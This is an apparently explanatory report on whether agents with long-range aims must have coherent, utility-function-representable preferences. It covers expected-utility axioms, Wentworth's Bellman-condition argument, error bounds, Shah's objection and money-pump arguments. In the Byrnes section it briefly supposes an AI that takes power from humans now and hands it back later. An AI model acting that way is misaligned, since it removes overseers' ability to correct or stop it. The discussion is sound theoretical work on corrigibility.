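# Coherent values and consistent preferences in agents that act on distant consequences

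## Preferences, utility and how far an agent's aims reach

In decision theory and research on artificial agents, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its preferences are coherent if a single utility function could represent them all. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its standard form in 1944, as a theory of choice under risk. Since at least 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict how very capable machines would behave, but they still disagree about how much they can predict with it.

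One claim in that dispute is that an agent needs coherent values if it pursues results far in the future or across many areas of the world. Coherent values here are preferences that one utility function over outcomes could represent. The argument is that such an agent makes many separate choices, which must fit together to bring those results about.

It is close to common sense that an agent's choices must fit together. The claim that they fit together only if a utility function represents them is much stronger, and whether it holds depends heavily on what counts as an outcome and how far ahead the agent looks.

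### From preferences to numbers

An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences are about. It may be an end state (how the world stands at the last date that counts), the state at some given date, or a whole history, which is the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The same behaviour can look wasteful under one reading and sensible under another. Someone who flies somewhere and back ends up where she began with less money, so if only end states count, she has wasted the fare. The research group AI Impacts uses the example of airline customers in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* to explain that nobody worries about this because the customers wanted the trip, which is part of a history.

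A preference relation records whether an agent prefers one outcome to another or is indifferent between them. The relation is complete if it covers every pair of outcomes. A missing comparison is different from indifference. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives the example of a voter who knows nothing about either of two candidates, as opposed to one who knows both and thinks them equally suited. The relation is transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity are enough to construct a utility function. We can number the outcomes in order from worst to best, giving ties the same number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 300 works as well as 1, 2, 3.

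An agent that is unsure what its actions will bring about needs more than a ranking of outcomes. The wiki page *Values* gives a simple example in which going left leaves the world as it is, while going right leads to something good or something bad. The agent prefers good to neutral and neutral to bad, but to choose, it must also judge whether the chance of the good outcome makes up for the risk of the bad one. Decision theorists call a list of outcomes with a probability for each a lottery. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, p₁u(A₁) + p₂u(A₂) + … .

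Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when expected utility represents an agent's preferences over lotteries. They needed four axioms, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts in plain words much like these:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences among lotteries never run in a circle.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference. Given a good, a middling and a bad lottery, some mixture of good and bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
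- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

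The construction gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. This p is the outcome's utility. In the left-or-right case, an agent that is indifferent at p = 0.7 gives the neutral outcome a utility of 0.7, and it goes right only if the good result has a better than 70 per cent chance. Independence then allows one to replace every outcome inside a complicated lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst, which leaves only an overall chance of the best. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

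The theorem describes preferences that satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason to think that any particular agent's preferences do. People's often don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, goes through the best-known case, the Allais paradox. Offered a certain $1 million or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, most subjects take the certain million. Offered a 50 per cent chance of $1 million or a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, most choose the chance of $5 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, where heads means no prize, so the independence axiom requires the same choice both times. No utilities fit both choices. If no money has a utility of zero, taking the certain million requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and taking the 45 per cent chance requires the reverse. Whether such a pattern harms the agent is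 a separate question, which arguments from sure loss, such as money pumps, are meant to settle.

### A choice in two steps

Many actions are useful only in combination with later ones. Suppose an agent has a field, a sack of seed and two seasons. In spring it either sells or sows the seed, and in autumn it chooses again. A reward is a number assigned to a single step. The outcomes in this example are histories, and the utility of each history is the sum of its rewards.

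| Spring action | Reward | Autumn action | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the seed | 3 | Rent out the bare field | 2 | 5 |
| Sell the seed | 3 | Leave the field idle | 0 | 3 |
| Sow the seed | 0 | Harvest the crop | 9 | 9 |
| Sow the seed | 0 | Let animals graze the crop | 4 | 4 |

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, for instance "sow in spring; in autumn, harvest if there is a crop and otherwise rent out the field". The value function gives the best final result reachable from each state at each time, as the agent estimates it, and one fills it in from the end. In autumn a sown field can still bring in 9 and a bare field 2. In spring, then, sowing leads to 0 + 9 and selling to 3 + 2, so the value at the start is 9. (The rule at work, that a state's value equals the best available sum of next reward and next value, is the Bellman condition, on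 which the planning argument turns.)

The horizon is the last date or step whose consequences count in the agent's aims. An agent whose horizon is the end of spring sells, since 3 is more than 0, but one whose horizon is the end of autumn sows. Uncertainty can change the choice again. If the harvest fails half the time and then brings in nothing, harvesting is a lottery worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and selling becomes the better first step.

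Sowing is a good first move only if the agent will later harvest. If it sows and then lets animals eat the crop, it ends with 4, when it could have had 5 by selling. The agent with the short horizon doesn't face this problem, because its choice doesn't depend on what happens in autumn.

"Reward" can also mean the score a training process uses to adjust a system, which is its usual meaning in machine learning. Levine warns that a system trained on some reward often does not end up with that reward as its utility function, so a long-term reward in training is, by itself, weak evidence that the trained system has a long horizon.

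### Reacting, planning and the reach of aims

A thermostat may run for twenty years, but it responds only to the present temperature. In Levine's example, a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater chills the room it was built to warm, and cools harder as the temperature drops. The device doesn't track the effects of its switching. A chess engine, by contrast, compares moves by the positions they lead to many moves later.

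*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a policy as planning towards goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting which favoured outcomes that behaviour will produce. Its clearest example is PlaNet, a learning agent from 2018. At each step, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions over a limited number of future steps, predicts the results of each with a learned model of its environment, and adds up the rewards that another learned model assigns to those results. Many systems lack these separate models, but a single neural network might do something equivalent inside its weights. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far existing networks did so.

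An agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead its aims reach, differs from the "time horizon" in reports on AI progress, which measures task length. That measure is the time a skilled human needs for jobs that the system completes about half the time. Levine puts it at about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026. A system could finish a sixteen-hour job without having any aims that reach beyond the end of the job.

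Ngo and colleagues call goals broadly scoped when they extend over long timeframes, large scales or many tasks. Separating scope in time from scope over areas of the world helps clarify the claim about coherence, because each requires choices to fit together in a different way.

When an agent's aims reach further into the future, the value of an early choice depends on more later choices. If the agent has two options at every step, there are four possible histories after two steps and 1,024 after ten, and how good the first move is depends on which history the agent will follow.

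The range of areas an agent's aims cover matters when those areas compete for the same resources. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who wants to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant for one child costs $1 million and saves one. If the administrator funds the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved thirty. To rule out every reallocation that would save more lives for the same money, he must act as if a life had one price throughout the hospital, say $500,000, accepting whatever saves lives for less and refusing whatever costs more. He need not have the figure in mind, and the rule breaks down when an option is too large for the remaining budget. Yudkowsky also assumes, without arguing for it, that the administrator ought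 to want the most lives saved.

The wards need a common price because they share a budget. If each ward had money that nobody could move, different prices in different wards would waste nothing. The pressure towards consistency therefore comes from shared resources rather than from breadth alone. An agent can also have one kind of scope without the other. A chess engine looks far ahead over a single board, while an ambulance dispatcher may cover a whole city for the next half hour. When an agent's aims are both broad and long-term, money spent on one ward this year is also unavailable to every other ward next year.

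### Three uses of "coherent"

In the claim above, "coherent" describes preferences that fit a utility function. Other writers use the word for behaviour that keeps to one goal over time. In work on language models, it can also mean that a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. This report calls the failure of this last property error-incoherence, defined as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts.

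An agent can easily have some of these properties without others. If a model always answers that it prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, its answers never vary, but no utility function fits them. A shopper who trades off forty kinds of goods at fixed rates has coherent preferences but no single goal in the everyday sense. A traveller who tosses a coin to choose between two equally quick roads keeps the same destination while her route changes from day to day. An experiment that measures one of these properties may therefore not measure the others.

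Calling an agent's preferences coherent is informative only if we specify what counts as an outcome and rule out constant utility functions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any behaviour is consistent with coherence if the agent's utility function can rate the history it actually produced above all others. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches would then count as coherent. So would any agent with a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number.

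### Where the claim came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that systems able to improve themselves would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. His talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), begins with the example of a chess robot that should also play checkers and so has to weigh one game against the other. He argued that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources without gaining anything it values. Market competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that others currently exploit, whereas a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. Self-modification can also have lasting consequences, because a machine that accidentally changed its goals would, by its present standards, act badly for the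 rest of its existence.

Yudkowsky generalized the argument and removed its assumption that the agent improves itself. He holds that observers can describe an agent as acting on probabilities and utilities if it is not visibly wasting things it wants. He concedes in a note that he gives only intuitive arguments that theorems to this effect ought to exist, not proofs. According to the top comment under the essay, he never relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which readers often take to be the whole case. He defers to other results, above all Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which states that a rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or does worse than a rule that matches it.

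Critics doubt that the theorems prove this much. *There are no coherence theorems* collects statements of the claim and rejects them. AI Impacts takes a middle position, that agents with preferences are under some pressure to become coherent, but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter.

None of these texts is based on observing artificial agents. The evidence now includes arguments from planning, sure loss and discounting; formal models; accounts of what training does to a system; experiments on language models; and records of long runs. The planning argument bears most directly on how far an agent's aims reach. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* argues that coherence is interesting only in long-range planning, because even a rock's behaviour is consistent with maximising short-term utility.

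## The planning argument: why aims about the far future constrain choices

John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) begins its argument for that claim with something simpler than an agent, a program that computes Fibonacci numbers and keeps a list of those it has found. Each entry should equal the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, the list contains an error, whatever the other entries are. Wentworth calls such a list coherent when every small group of entries stands in the relation it should. If the first two entries and all the sums are right, the hundredth entry is right too, so many simple local checks together guarantee something about the whole list.

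A value function is the same kind of store, and it saves an agent from working out the whole future again at every step. Its neighbouring entries should satisfy the Bellman condition. Much of Wentworth's argument depends on the assumption that there are no rewards along the way, so that a state's value is the best value available at the next step.

### A number game

Wentworth's example is a one-player game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5 (otherwise this move does nothing), add 2, subtract 1, or apply a fourth rule. That rule halves an even number, but triples an odd number and then adds 1. A move that would take the number out of the range does nothing. (The essay's code checks the number before the move instead of after it, which would let 70 double to 140, so this example uses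 the rule as stated in words.) Only the final number earns points. Suppose the score equals that number.

Ten turns with four moves each allow 1,048,576 sequences. Working backwards, as with the field and the seed, takes much less work. Apart from the final scores, the player needs to fill in only 1,000 entries, one for each number at each turn. Each entry is the largest of four figures already in the table.

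Take a player who holds 23 and has two turns left:

| Move from 23 | New number | Best final number from there |
|---|---|---|
| Double if divisible by 5 | 23 | 70 |
| Add 2 | 25 | 76 |
| Subtract 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Triple and add 1 | 70 | 72 |

With two turns left, 23 has a value of 76, because the player can add 2 to reach 25, then triple that and add 1. Someone who looked only one move ahead would jump to 70 instead. Doubling 70 would leave the range, and the best remaining move, adding 2, reaches only 72.

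Suppose someone tampers with the table and changes the value of 25, with one turn left, from 76 to 60. The player compares the values 70, 60, 24 and 72, moves to position 70 and finishes on 72, four points short. The fault can be found without replaying the game, because the last move from 25 leads to 50, 27, 24 or 76, so its entry should be 76. If the entry at 23 was filled in before the tampering, it fails its check too, because it is still 76 while the best of the entries it depends on is now 72. If the player filled it in afterwards, it would be 72 and pass, and only the check at 25 would expose the error.

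Some wrong entries do more harm than others. If the value of 22 were listed as 40 instead of 24, the player would still prefer 25 and lose nothing. If it were listed as 80, the player would move to 22 and finish on 24, which is 52 points short.

### The same condition whatever the goal

Write V(x, t) for the stored value of state x at time t, and T for the final time. The Bellman condition is

V(x, t) = max V(x′, t + 1),

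where the maximum runs over the states x′ that the agent can reach from x in one step. At the end, V(x, T) = u(x), the utility of finishing in x.

These equations are enough to find the best route. The stored value can't rise from one step to the next, because V(x, t) is the largest of the values that can follow it, so no route can finish with more than the value at the start. An agent that always steps to the highest-valued next state keeps that value unchanged to the end, so it gets the best result available.

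The utility function appears only in the final column of the table. If the player in the number game wanted to finish as close to 50 as possible, nearly all the entries would change, but the entry for 23 would still have to equal the largest of the next-turn entries for 23, 25, 22 and 70. Wentworth concludes that the conditions depend on the environment and not on the agent's particular goal. An observer who knew a system's stored values and its possible moves could check whether the values met these conditions without knowing the system's goal.

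He also concludes that a system whose values break the condition maximises no utility function over end states. If he means this as a claim about behaviour, it is too strong. Suppose someone doubles every entry in the column for one turn left. The entry for 23 no longer matches the entries it depends on, yet the player ranks the four moves as before and finishes on 76. The condition is therefore sufficient for the best result, but not necessary.

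Outside toy games, stored values are usually learned, and learning can go wrong in many ways. Wentworth mentions Q-learning, which trains a system, often a neural network, to estimate how good each action is in each state. He thinks people learn to value things that serve their ends in a similar way, but also take values directly from one another. Someone who hears that broccoli is healthy may start to value broccoli, and someone who hears that spreading the word about a cause is very important may start to value doing that, whether or not it serves anything else she wants.

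### From stored values to choices

Many agents have no table to inspect, so in the second half of the essay Wentworth asks whether a policy, taken by itself, fits any coherent set of values. In an example of a policy that doesn't, an agent may hold a cookie, a carrot or a pizza at time 1. It would swap the cookie for a carrot, although it could keep the cookie. It would also swap the carrot for a pizza, and the pizza for a cookie.

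If the agent always takes the option with the higher value and picks at random when two options tie, then at time 2 the carrot must have a higher value than the cookie, the pizza a higher value than the carrot, and the cookie a higher value than the pizza. This is impossible, because the cookie would have to be worth more than itself. If the agent may break ties however it likes, a utility function can fit these choices, but only by giving all three foods the same value. If enough such cycles link enough outcomes, only a constant utility function fits.

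The three swaps belong to three different starting points at the same moment. No single run contains them all, and an observer who watched one run would see nothing stranger than a cookie becoming a carrot. To find the inconsistency one has to know what the agent would have done from the other starting points. (An agent that goes round the cycle in a single run and pays at each swap is the subject of the sure-loss argument.)

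In a sequel, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth turns the example into a theorem about deterministic environments, where the current state and the action determine the next state. He begins with a policy of staying put in a world where the agent could move from any state to any other. If this policy is optimal, state A must be at least as good as state B, because the agent stays in A when it could have ended in B. The agent would also stay in B when it could have ended in A, so the two must be equally good. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if all end states are equally good.

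The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose the agent can step to either A or B from each of two states, and it steps to A from one and to B from the other. For both choices to be optimal, A and B must have the same value at that time. Each value equals the utility of the end state the policy then reaches, so those two end states must have the same utility. If chains of such equalities link all the end states, only a constant utility function fits. Otherwise, one can group the tied end states, rank the groups by the remaining choices, and read off a utility function for which the policy is optimal.

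An actual rock also stays put, but it has no alternatives, so its behavior is compatible with every utility function over end states. The theorem is informative only when the agent could have done otherwise.

This also helps explain why a longer horizon constrains an agent more. A single turn leaves almost no room for inconsistent choices. From 23, two turns allow 16 different routes, which end on 13 different numbers, with two routes each to 22, 24 and 70. Ten turns allow more than a million routes but at most 100 final numbers, so on average more than ten thousand routes lead to each one. A player who cares only about the final number must treat all routes to the same number as equally good, and must rank the possible final numbers in the same order wherever it is.

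Wentworth calls the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. Random transitions are easy to add, since the value of an action becomes an average over the states it may lead to. Uncertainty about the current state is much harder to add. An agent that doesn't know its current state can't look up that state's value, and it may have reasons to change the world just to leave itself information for later. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no memory apart from the state. Nearly every real agent with distant aims is uncertain about its situation and remembers some of its past, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

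### How small errors add up

Real stored values are never exact, and *Coherence of Caches and Agents* does not specify how much worse an agent does as a result. The sequel has one paragraph on inexact values, which explains that if the agent is only approximately optimal, a reversal shows that two values differ by at most some small amount, rather than that they are equal. Deriving how much the agent loses takes only a few lines.

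Suppose that the end values are exact and that each earlier stored value is within δ of the largest value at the next step. Let W(x, t) be the true best result from x at time t. One step before the end, V differs from W by at most δ. Two steps before the end, it differs by at most 2δ, because the largest of several numbers can't shift by more than the number that shifts most, and the extra step adds an error of its own. At the start, T steps before the end, the gap is at most δT, so

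V(x₀, 0) ≥ W(x₀, 0) − δT.

Now let the agent follow its stored values. It always moves to the next state with the highest one, so along its path the stored value drops by at most δ per step. After T steps,

u(x_T) ≥ V(x₀, 0) − δT ≥ W(x₀, 0) − 2δT.

Following the stored values therefore loses at most 2δT. The factor of 2 is there because errors can make the best route look worse than it is and a poor route look better. (One can tighten the bound slightly to 2δ(T − 1), since the agent never consults the entry for the state it starts in.)

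A loss of nearly that size is possible. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors and then walks ten more steps with no further choices. The left corridor ends in a result worth 50 and the right in one worth 69. As the agent works backwards from the ends, the values it assigns rise by one point per step in the left corridor and fall by one point per step in the right, reaching 60 and 59 at the entrances. The agent therefore turns left and loses 19 points, although no two neighbouring values are out of line by more than one point.

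For a fixed tolerance, the guarantee requires tighter consistency as the horizon grows. An agent that wants to be sure of losing no more than 10 points needs δ to be at most 0.5 over ten steps, and at most 0.005 over a thousand. This is the most defensible quantitative version of the claim that distant aims require coherence, but it is a worst-case bound, and typical losses may be far smaller. Errors that don't change which option ranks highest cause no loss. Errors that fall either way at random partly cancel, so along a corridor of 100 steps they typically add up to about ten times a single error rather than a hundred. They cancel less when the agent has many options at each step, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

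In the bound, T counts the steps in the agent's calculation, not years or choices. Someone who plants an oak and leaves it alone for a century can value the planting by the grown tree in a single step. A trader who values each position by the one it leads to next may go through thousands of steps in a week. The agent in the corridors made only one choice, but its errors built up over every stored value between the entrance and the end. A distant aim therefore requires tight consistency only to the extent that the agent's estimate of the result depends on a chain of many stored values.

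The bound is standard in dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a problem backwards from its end. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, prove a version that allows rewards at every step and random transitions. If each update of the stored values is off by at most ε and the horizon is H steps, acting on those values loses at most 2Hε. They cite a 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis for techniques of this kind. *CC-AOS* (2026) contains a similar result for problems in which the only decision at each step is whether to stop or continue. The loss in these problems is at most twice the sum of the errors at each step, a bound that also covers cases where some estimates are much worse than others.

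Efroni and colleagues also show how an agent can get by with less consistent values. If it searches h steps ahead and uses its stored values only where the search ends, the bound on its loss falls to 2Hε/h. With a horizon H of 100 steps and errors ε of 0.1, an agent loses at most 20 if it looks one step ahead and at most 2 if it looks ten steps ahead. Searching further takes more computation. With four moves per step, a naive ten-step search covers over a million sequences, although the computation their own method needs grows only in proportion to the number of states within reach. An agent with plenty of computing power can therefore recompute much of what another would have to store consistently.

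Searching further ahead does not correct an agent's prediction errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent's predicted probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε in total. Over H steps, the best plan according to those predictions can fall short of the truly best plan by as much as H(H − 1)ε, which grows roughly with the square of the horizon. If ε is 0.01, the shortfall can reach 0.9 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and 99 out of a possible 100 over a hundred. These too are worst cases, but an agent's values may satisfy the Bellman condition perfectly under its own predictions and still lead to poor choices. For very distant aims, accurate prediction could well be both harder to achieve and more important than consistent values.

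### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

The main objection to this argument is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the twitching robot illustrated. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) shows how to construct one. For any policy, let h be the history so far and a the next action, and set U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets one unit at every step, and no other policy can do as well. In the number game, a player who always subtracts 1 goes from 23 to 21 in two turns, when they could have reached 76. Their choices are still optimal under a utility function that assigns one unit to each subtraction.

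Shah, who works on AI safety, argues that an agent's intelligence does not imply that it has goals. One of his examples is an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. It could in principle have an excellent model of the world that has no effect on what it does. This agent counts as a utility maximiser and cannot be exploited, but few people would say that it is trying to achieve anything. Shah accepts that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would mostly be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple to be written down, and simple functions tend to favour particular results.

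Wentworth's theorem does not constrain Shah's construction. A policy is inconsistent when it ranks the same two outcomes differently from different positions. If an outcome is a whole history, different routes never lead to the same outcome. The million routes through the number game then count as separate outcomes, and the player never faces the same pair twice.

Short-term rewards are just as permissive. Take any table of values V, however badly corrupted, and any action a that leads from x to x′. Define the reward for that action as

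u(t, x, a) = V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1).

(The comments under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* contain a similar formula with the sign reversed.) The reward plus the value of the next state now equals V(x, t) for every available action, so the maximum is also V(x, t) and the Bellman condition with rewards holds everywhere.

In the tampered table, 23 had a value of 76 with two turns left, and 25 had a value of 60 with one turn left. The formula gives a reward of 16 for the move from 23 to 25 and −16 for the move from 25 to 76. With these rewards, the entry that looked damaged now looks accurate for a player who enjoys arriving at 25 and hates leaving it for 76.

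These rewards make the values consistent, but they give every action the same total, so any policy would be optimal. To single out the policy the agent follows, one must also subtract some positive amount from the reward of each action it doesn't take. Rewards chosen this way can make any table of values consistent with any policy.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth replies that the objection mistakes what coherence is about. He says the question is whether the system fits a utility function over some particular thing, such as the state of the world long after the choices, rather than a utility function over anything. He compares this with electric fields. One can produce any field by placing charges freely, so the field is unconstrained if charges can be anywhere. In a region known to be free of charges, the field must obey strict equations, which one can check without knowing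 where the charges outside it are. In the same way, he argues, an inconsistent system can pass for a utility maximiser only if short-range rewards dominate its behaviour.

He is right about the mathematics, but the mathematics doesn't show whether a given agent's aims are of the kind that makes the test informative. Shah had already written that utility functions over snapshots of the world can't capture everything people care about, and that there is no reason to simply assume an AI system would have one.

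### Wanting a result and caring how one gets there

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, argues that many agents, including people, have both preferences over future states and other kinds of preferences. A preference over future states judges a course of action by the state of the world after it ends, especially long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. In one of his examples, a restaurant customer keeps paying to exchange one pizza for another, which isn't a waste of money if he enjoys making the waiter run.

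In a comment under Wentworth's essay, Byrnes gives a more ordinary example. Bob wants to be out of debt eventually, but he also wants to always act with honour and integrity. Unlike a rock, Bob plans ahead, yet he will sometimes reject the fastest way to clear his debts, so a utility function over his final bank balance doesn't describe his choices.

Byrnes's main example is a corrigible AI, by which he means one that lets people switch it off and does not try to influence whether they do. He imagines a system that scores each plan on how far it will lead to a universe with many paperclips and how far it amounts to humans remaining in control, then combines the two scores. The demand for continued control can't be replaced by a demand about the final outcome, because a machine that aimed only for humans to be in control eventually might take power from them now and hand it back much later.

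In *consequentialism and corrigibility*, a later comment thread about the essay, Byrnes says that someone who cares about the state of the universe in both 3000 and 4000 AD still has preferences purely over future states, provided that the period in which they act plays no large part in the decision. This distinction works for a project with a clear end. But an agent that is still acting in 3500 is partway through its course of action in 3000, so for agents that never stop, the difference between result and conduct is a matter of degree.

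How much of the planning argument applies to someone like Bob depends on how conduct enters his aims. If his aims strictly prohibit some actions, nearly all of it still applies. The prohibition removes those actions, and the Bellman condition holds as before with the maximum taken over the rest. For example, a player in the number game might refuse on principle to triple. From 23 with two turns left, this player's best plan is to add 2 and then double, finishing on 50 instead of 76. Given that refusal, moving to 25 is still the only right choice, since staying on 23 leads to 25 at best and moving to 22 leads to 24.

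When an agent cares about a promise or its past conduct, the same state may call for different actions depending on what came before. The planning argument can handle this by counting the record of what came before as part of the state. For example, a player who cares about the final number and whether they have ever tripled distinguishes at most 200 outcomes instead of 100, still far fewer than the million routes through a ten-turn game. The constraint weakens only as the record grows longer, and it disappears when the record contains the entire history, which is Shah's case. Someone who wants a distant result and has a few definite scruples is much closer to Wentworth's agent than to Shah's.

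An agent may instead trade conduct off against results. Suppose tripling causes the player discomfort equivalent to losing a fixed number of points. With one turn left on 25, the player declines to triple and accepts 50 instead of 76, so the discomfort must be worth at least 26 points. With one turn left on 7, the same player triples and gets 22 when the best alternative was 9, so the discomfort must be worth at most 13. If every point counts the same, no fixed value for the discomfort fits both choices, and the player could have had more points for the same discomfort by tripling at 25 and not at 7. The hospital administrator's problem has the same structure, with dialysis machines in place of conduct. An agent with mixed aims must still be consistent, but in how it trades conduct against results rather than in how it pursues results alone.

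Such an agent will also give up only a limited amount of the final result for the sake of its conduct. Suppose that conduct over the whole run can add between 0 and K to its total utility. The agent then never accepts a final result more than K below the best available, because conduct could not make up the difference. If K is a single amount, such as the value Bob places on never having lied, it does not grow with the horizon, and for large enough stakes Bob will act much as if he cared only about the result. If every step has its own small conduct score, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, as the 2δT bound does, because a small reward at each step shifts the stored values just as a small error would. From the results alone, it can be impossible to distinguish an agent with slight scruples about each action from one with slightly inconsistent values.

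Byrnes grants that a machine that cared only about future paperclips would make more of them than one that also cared about keeping humans in control. He regards this as a fact about the situation rather than a flaw in the design, and he points out that people have invented rocket engines despite having mixed aims. Whether competition or training would erode an agent's concern for its conduct is a separate question, about what pushes agents towards coherence.

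This treatment doesn't cover some concerns about conduct. A commenter under Byrnes's essay objects that being able to switch a machine off is a fact about what would happen if someone tried, not about what actually happens. A person may likewise care about being someone who would return a lost wallet, even if she never finds one. The value of a state then depends partly on what the agent would do in situations that never come about, so one can't calculate it by working backwards from the results that follow, and the Bellman condition in its ordinary form doesn't apply.

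Byrnes's critic in the *consequentialism and corrigibility* thread makes a more practical complaint, that Byrnes never writes down how the two scores trade off. The critic wants the idea in mathematical form, in a toy environment if necessary, because otherwise one can imagine a different balance in each case and not notice that the balances conflict. Byrnes answers that nobody yet knows how to formalise concepts as fuzzy and extended in time as "the humans remain in control", and that he was rebutting an argument that the approach must fail, not presenting a finished design. That may be a fair defence of a research direction, but the critic's demand matters for anyone who wants to test an agent for coherence. The refusal to triple at 25 and the tripling at 7 conflict only because the price was fixed in advance, and an observer who could adjust it after each choice would never find a contradiction.

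## The sure-loss argument: what inconsistent preferences cost

Two conflicting choices show that an agent is inconsistent, but they don't show that the inconsistency leaves it worse off. Sure-loss arguments are meant to show that it does, one axiom of expected utility at a time. Each argument describes a situation in which an agent that violates the axiom follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. Most of these situations are money pumps, which are series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it with less than it had and nothing gained.

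### Preferences that run in a circle

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive version of the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He begins with an example about a corrupt dean in 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate has her first offer back and is $60 poorer.

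If she never looks beyond the next swap, nothing stops her from going round again. Thirty swaps cost her $600, and three hundred cost $6,000, which is more than a year's salary. (This assumes that her preferences among the contracts stay the same as she gets poorer.)

Whether a candidate who foresaw the whole series would enter it depends on what the dean does after a refusal. Suppose a refusal ends the series. With one offer left, she accepts. With two left, she refuses, because if she accepted she would also accept the last offer and end up with a contract she likes less than her present one. With three left, she accepts, because she knows she will refuse the next. Working backwards, as with the Bellman condition, she accepts when the number of remaining offers is odd and refuses when it is even. If there are three offers, she therefore pays $20 for a contract she prefers and refuses the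 second offer, while if there are 30 or 300 she refuses the first and pays nothing. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this kind of pump.

The result changes if the dean makes a fixed number of offers and repeats any that she refuses. Each refusal then only makes her finish one step earlier in the circle, and she prefers each step to the one before. So she accepts every offer, and knowingly pays $6,000 over 300 offers. Gustafsson thinks this version is open to challenge because it assumes that she would still choose rationally, and trust herself to do so, after making an irrational choice.

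His preferred version avoids that assumption. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. The first is to pay $20 and keep the full professorship. The second is the associate professorship and the third is the assistant professorship, both free. The candidate would take the third offer if she reached it. She would rather be an associate than an assistant professor, so she would take the second offer if she reached that one. And since she prefers the full professorship to the associate one even when it costs her $20, she takes the first offer and pays for a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all three.

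The dean can take more money from her by adding offers before the existing ones. If she expects to end with the full professorship less $20, she would rather have the assistant professorship less $20. She would rather have the associate professorship less $20 than the assistant professorship less $20, and the full professorship less $40 than the associate professorship less $20. Every three extra offers add $20 to her loss, and Gustafsson describes a version in which the victim loses more than $1 million.

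| How the candidate chooses | 3 offers | 30 offers | 300 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next swap | $60 | $600 | $6,000 |
| Foresees the series, and a refusal ends it | $20, for a contract she prefers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Foresees the series, and the dean repeats refused offers | $60 | $600 | $6,000 |
| Foresees the series, and can pay at the start to end it | $20 | $200 | $2,000 |

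Foresight therefore protects an agent with circular preferences only from some exploiters. The candidate might still try to escape the argument by describing the outcomes more finely. She could say that a full professorship she paid $20 for, when she could have had it free, is a different and worse outcome than the same contract and bank balance reached another way. Gustafsson replies that if agents could draw such distinctions without limit, any series of choices would count as rational. Shah's utility function over histories raised the same difficulty for the planning argument. Gustafsson's solution treats two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. That seems sensible, but it requires deciding which differences are reasonable to care about before the argument can start.

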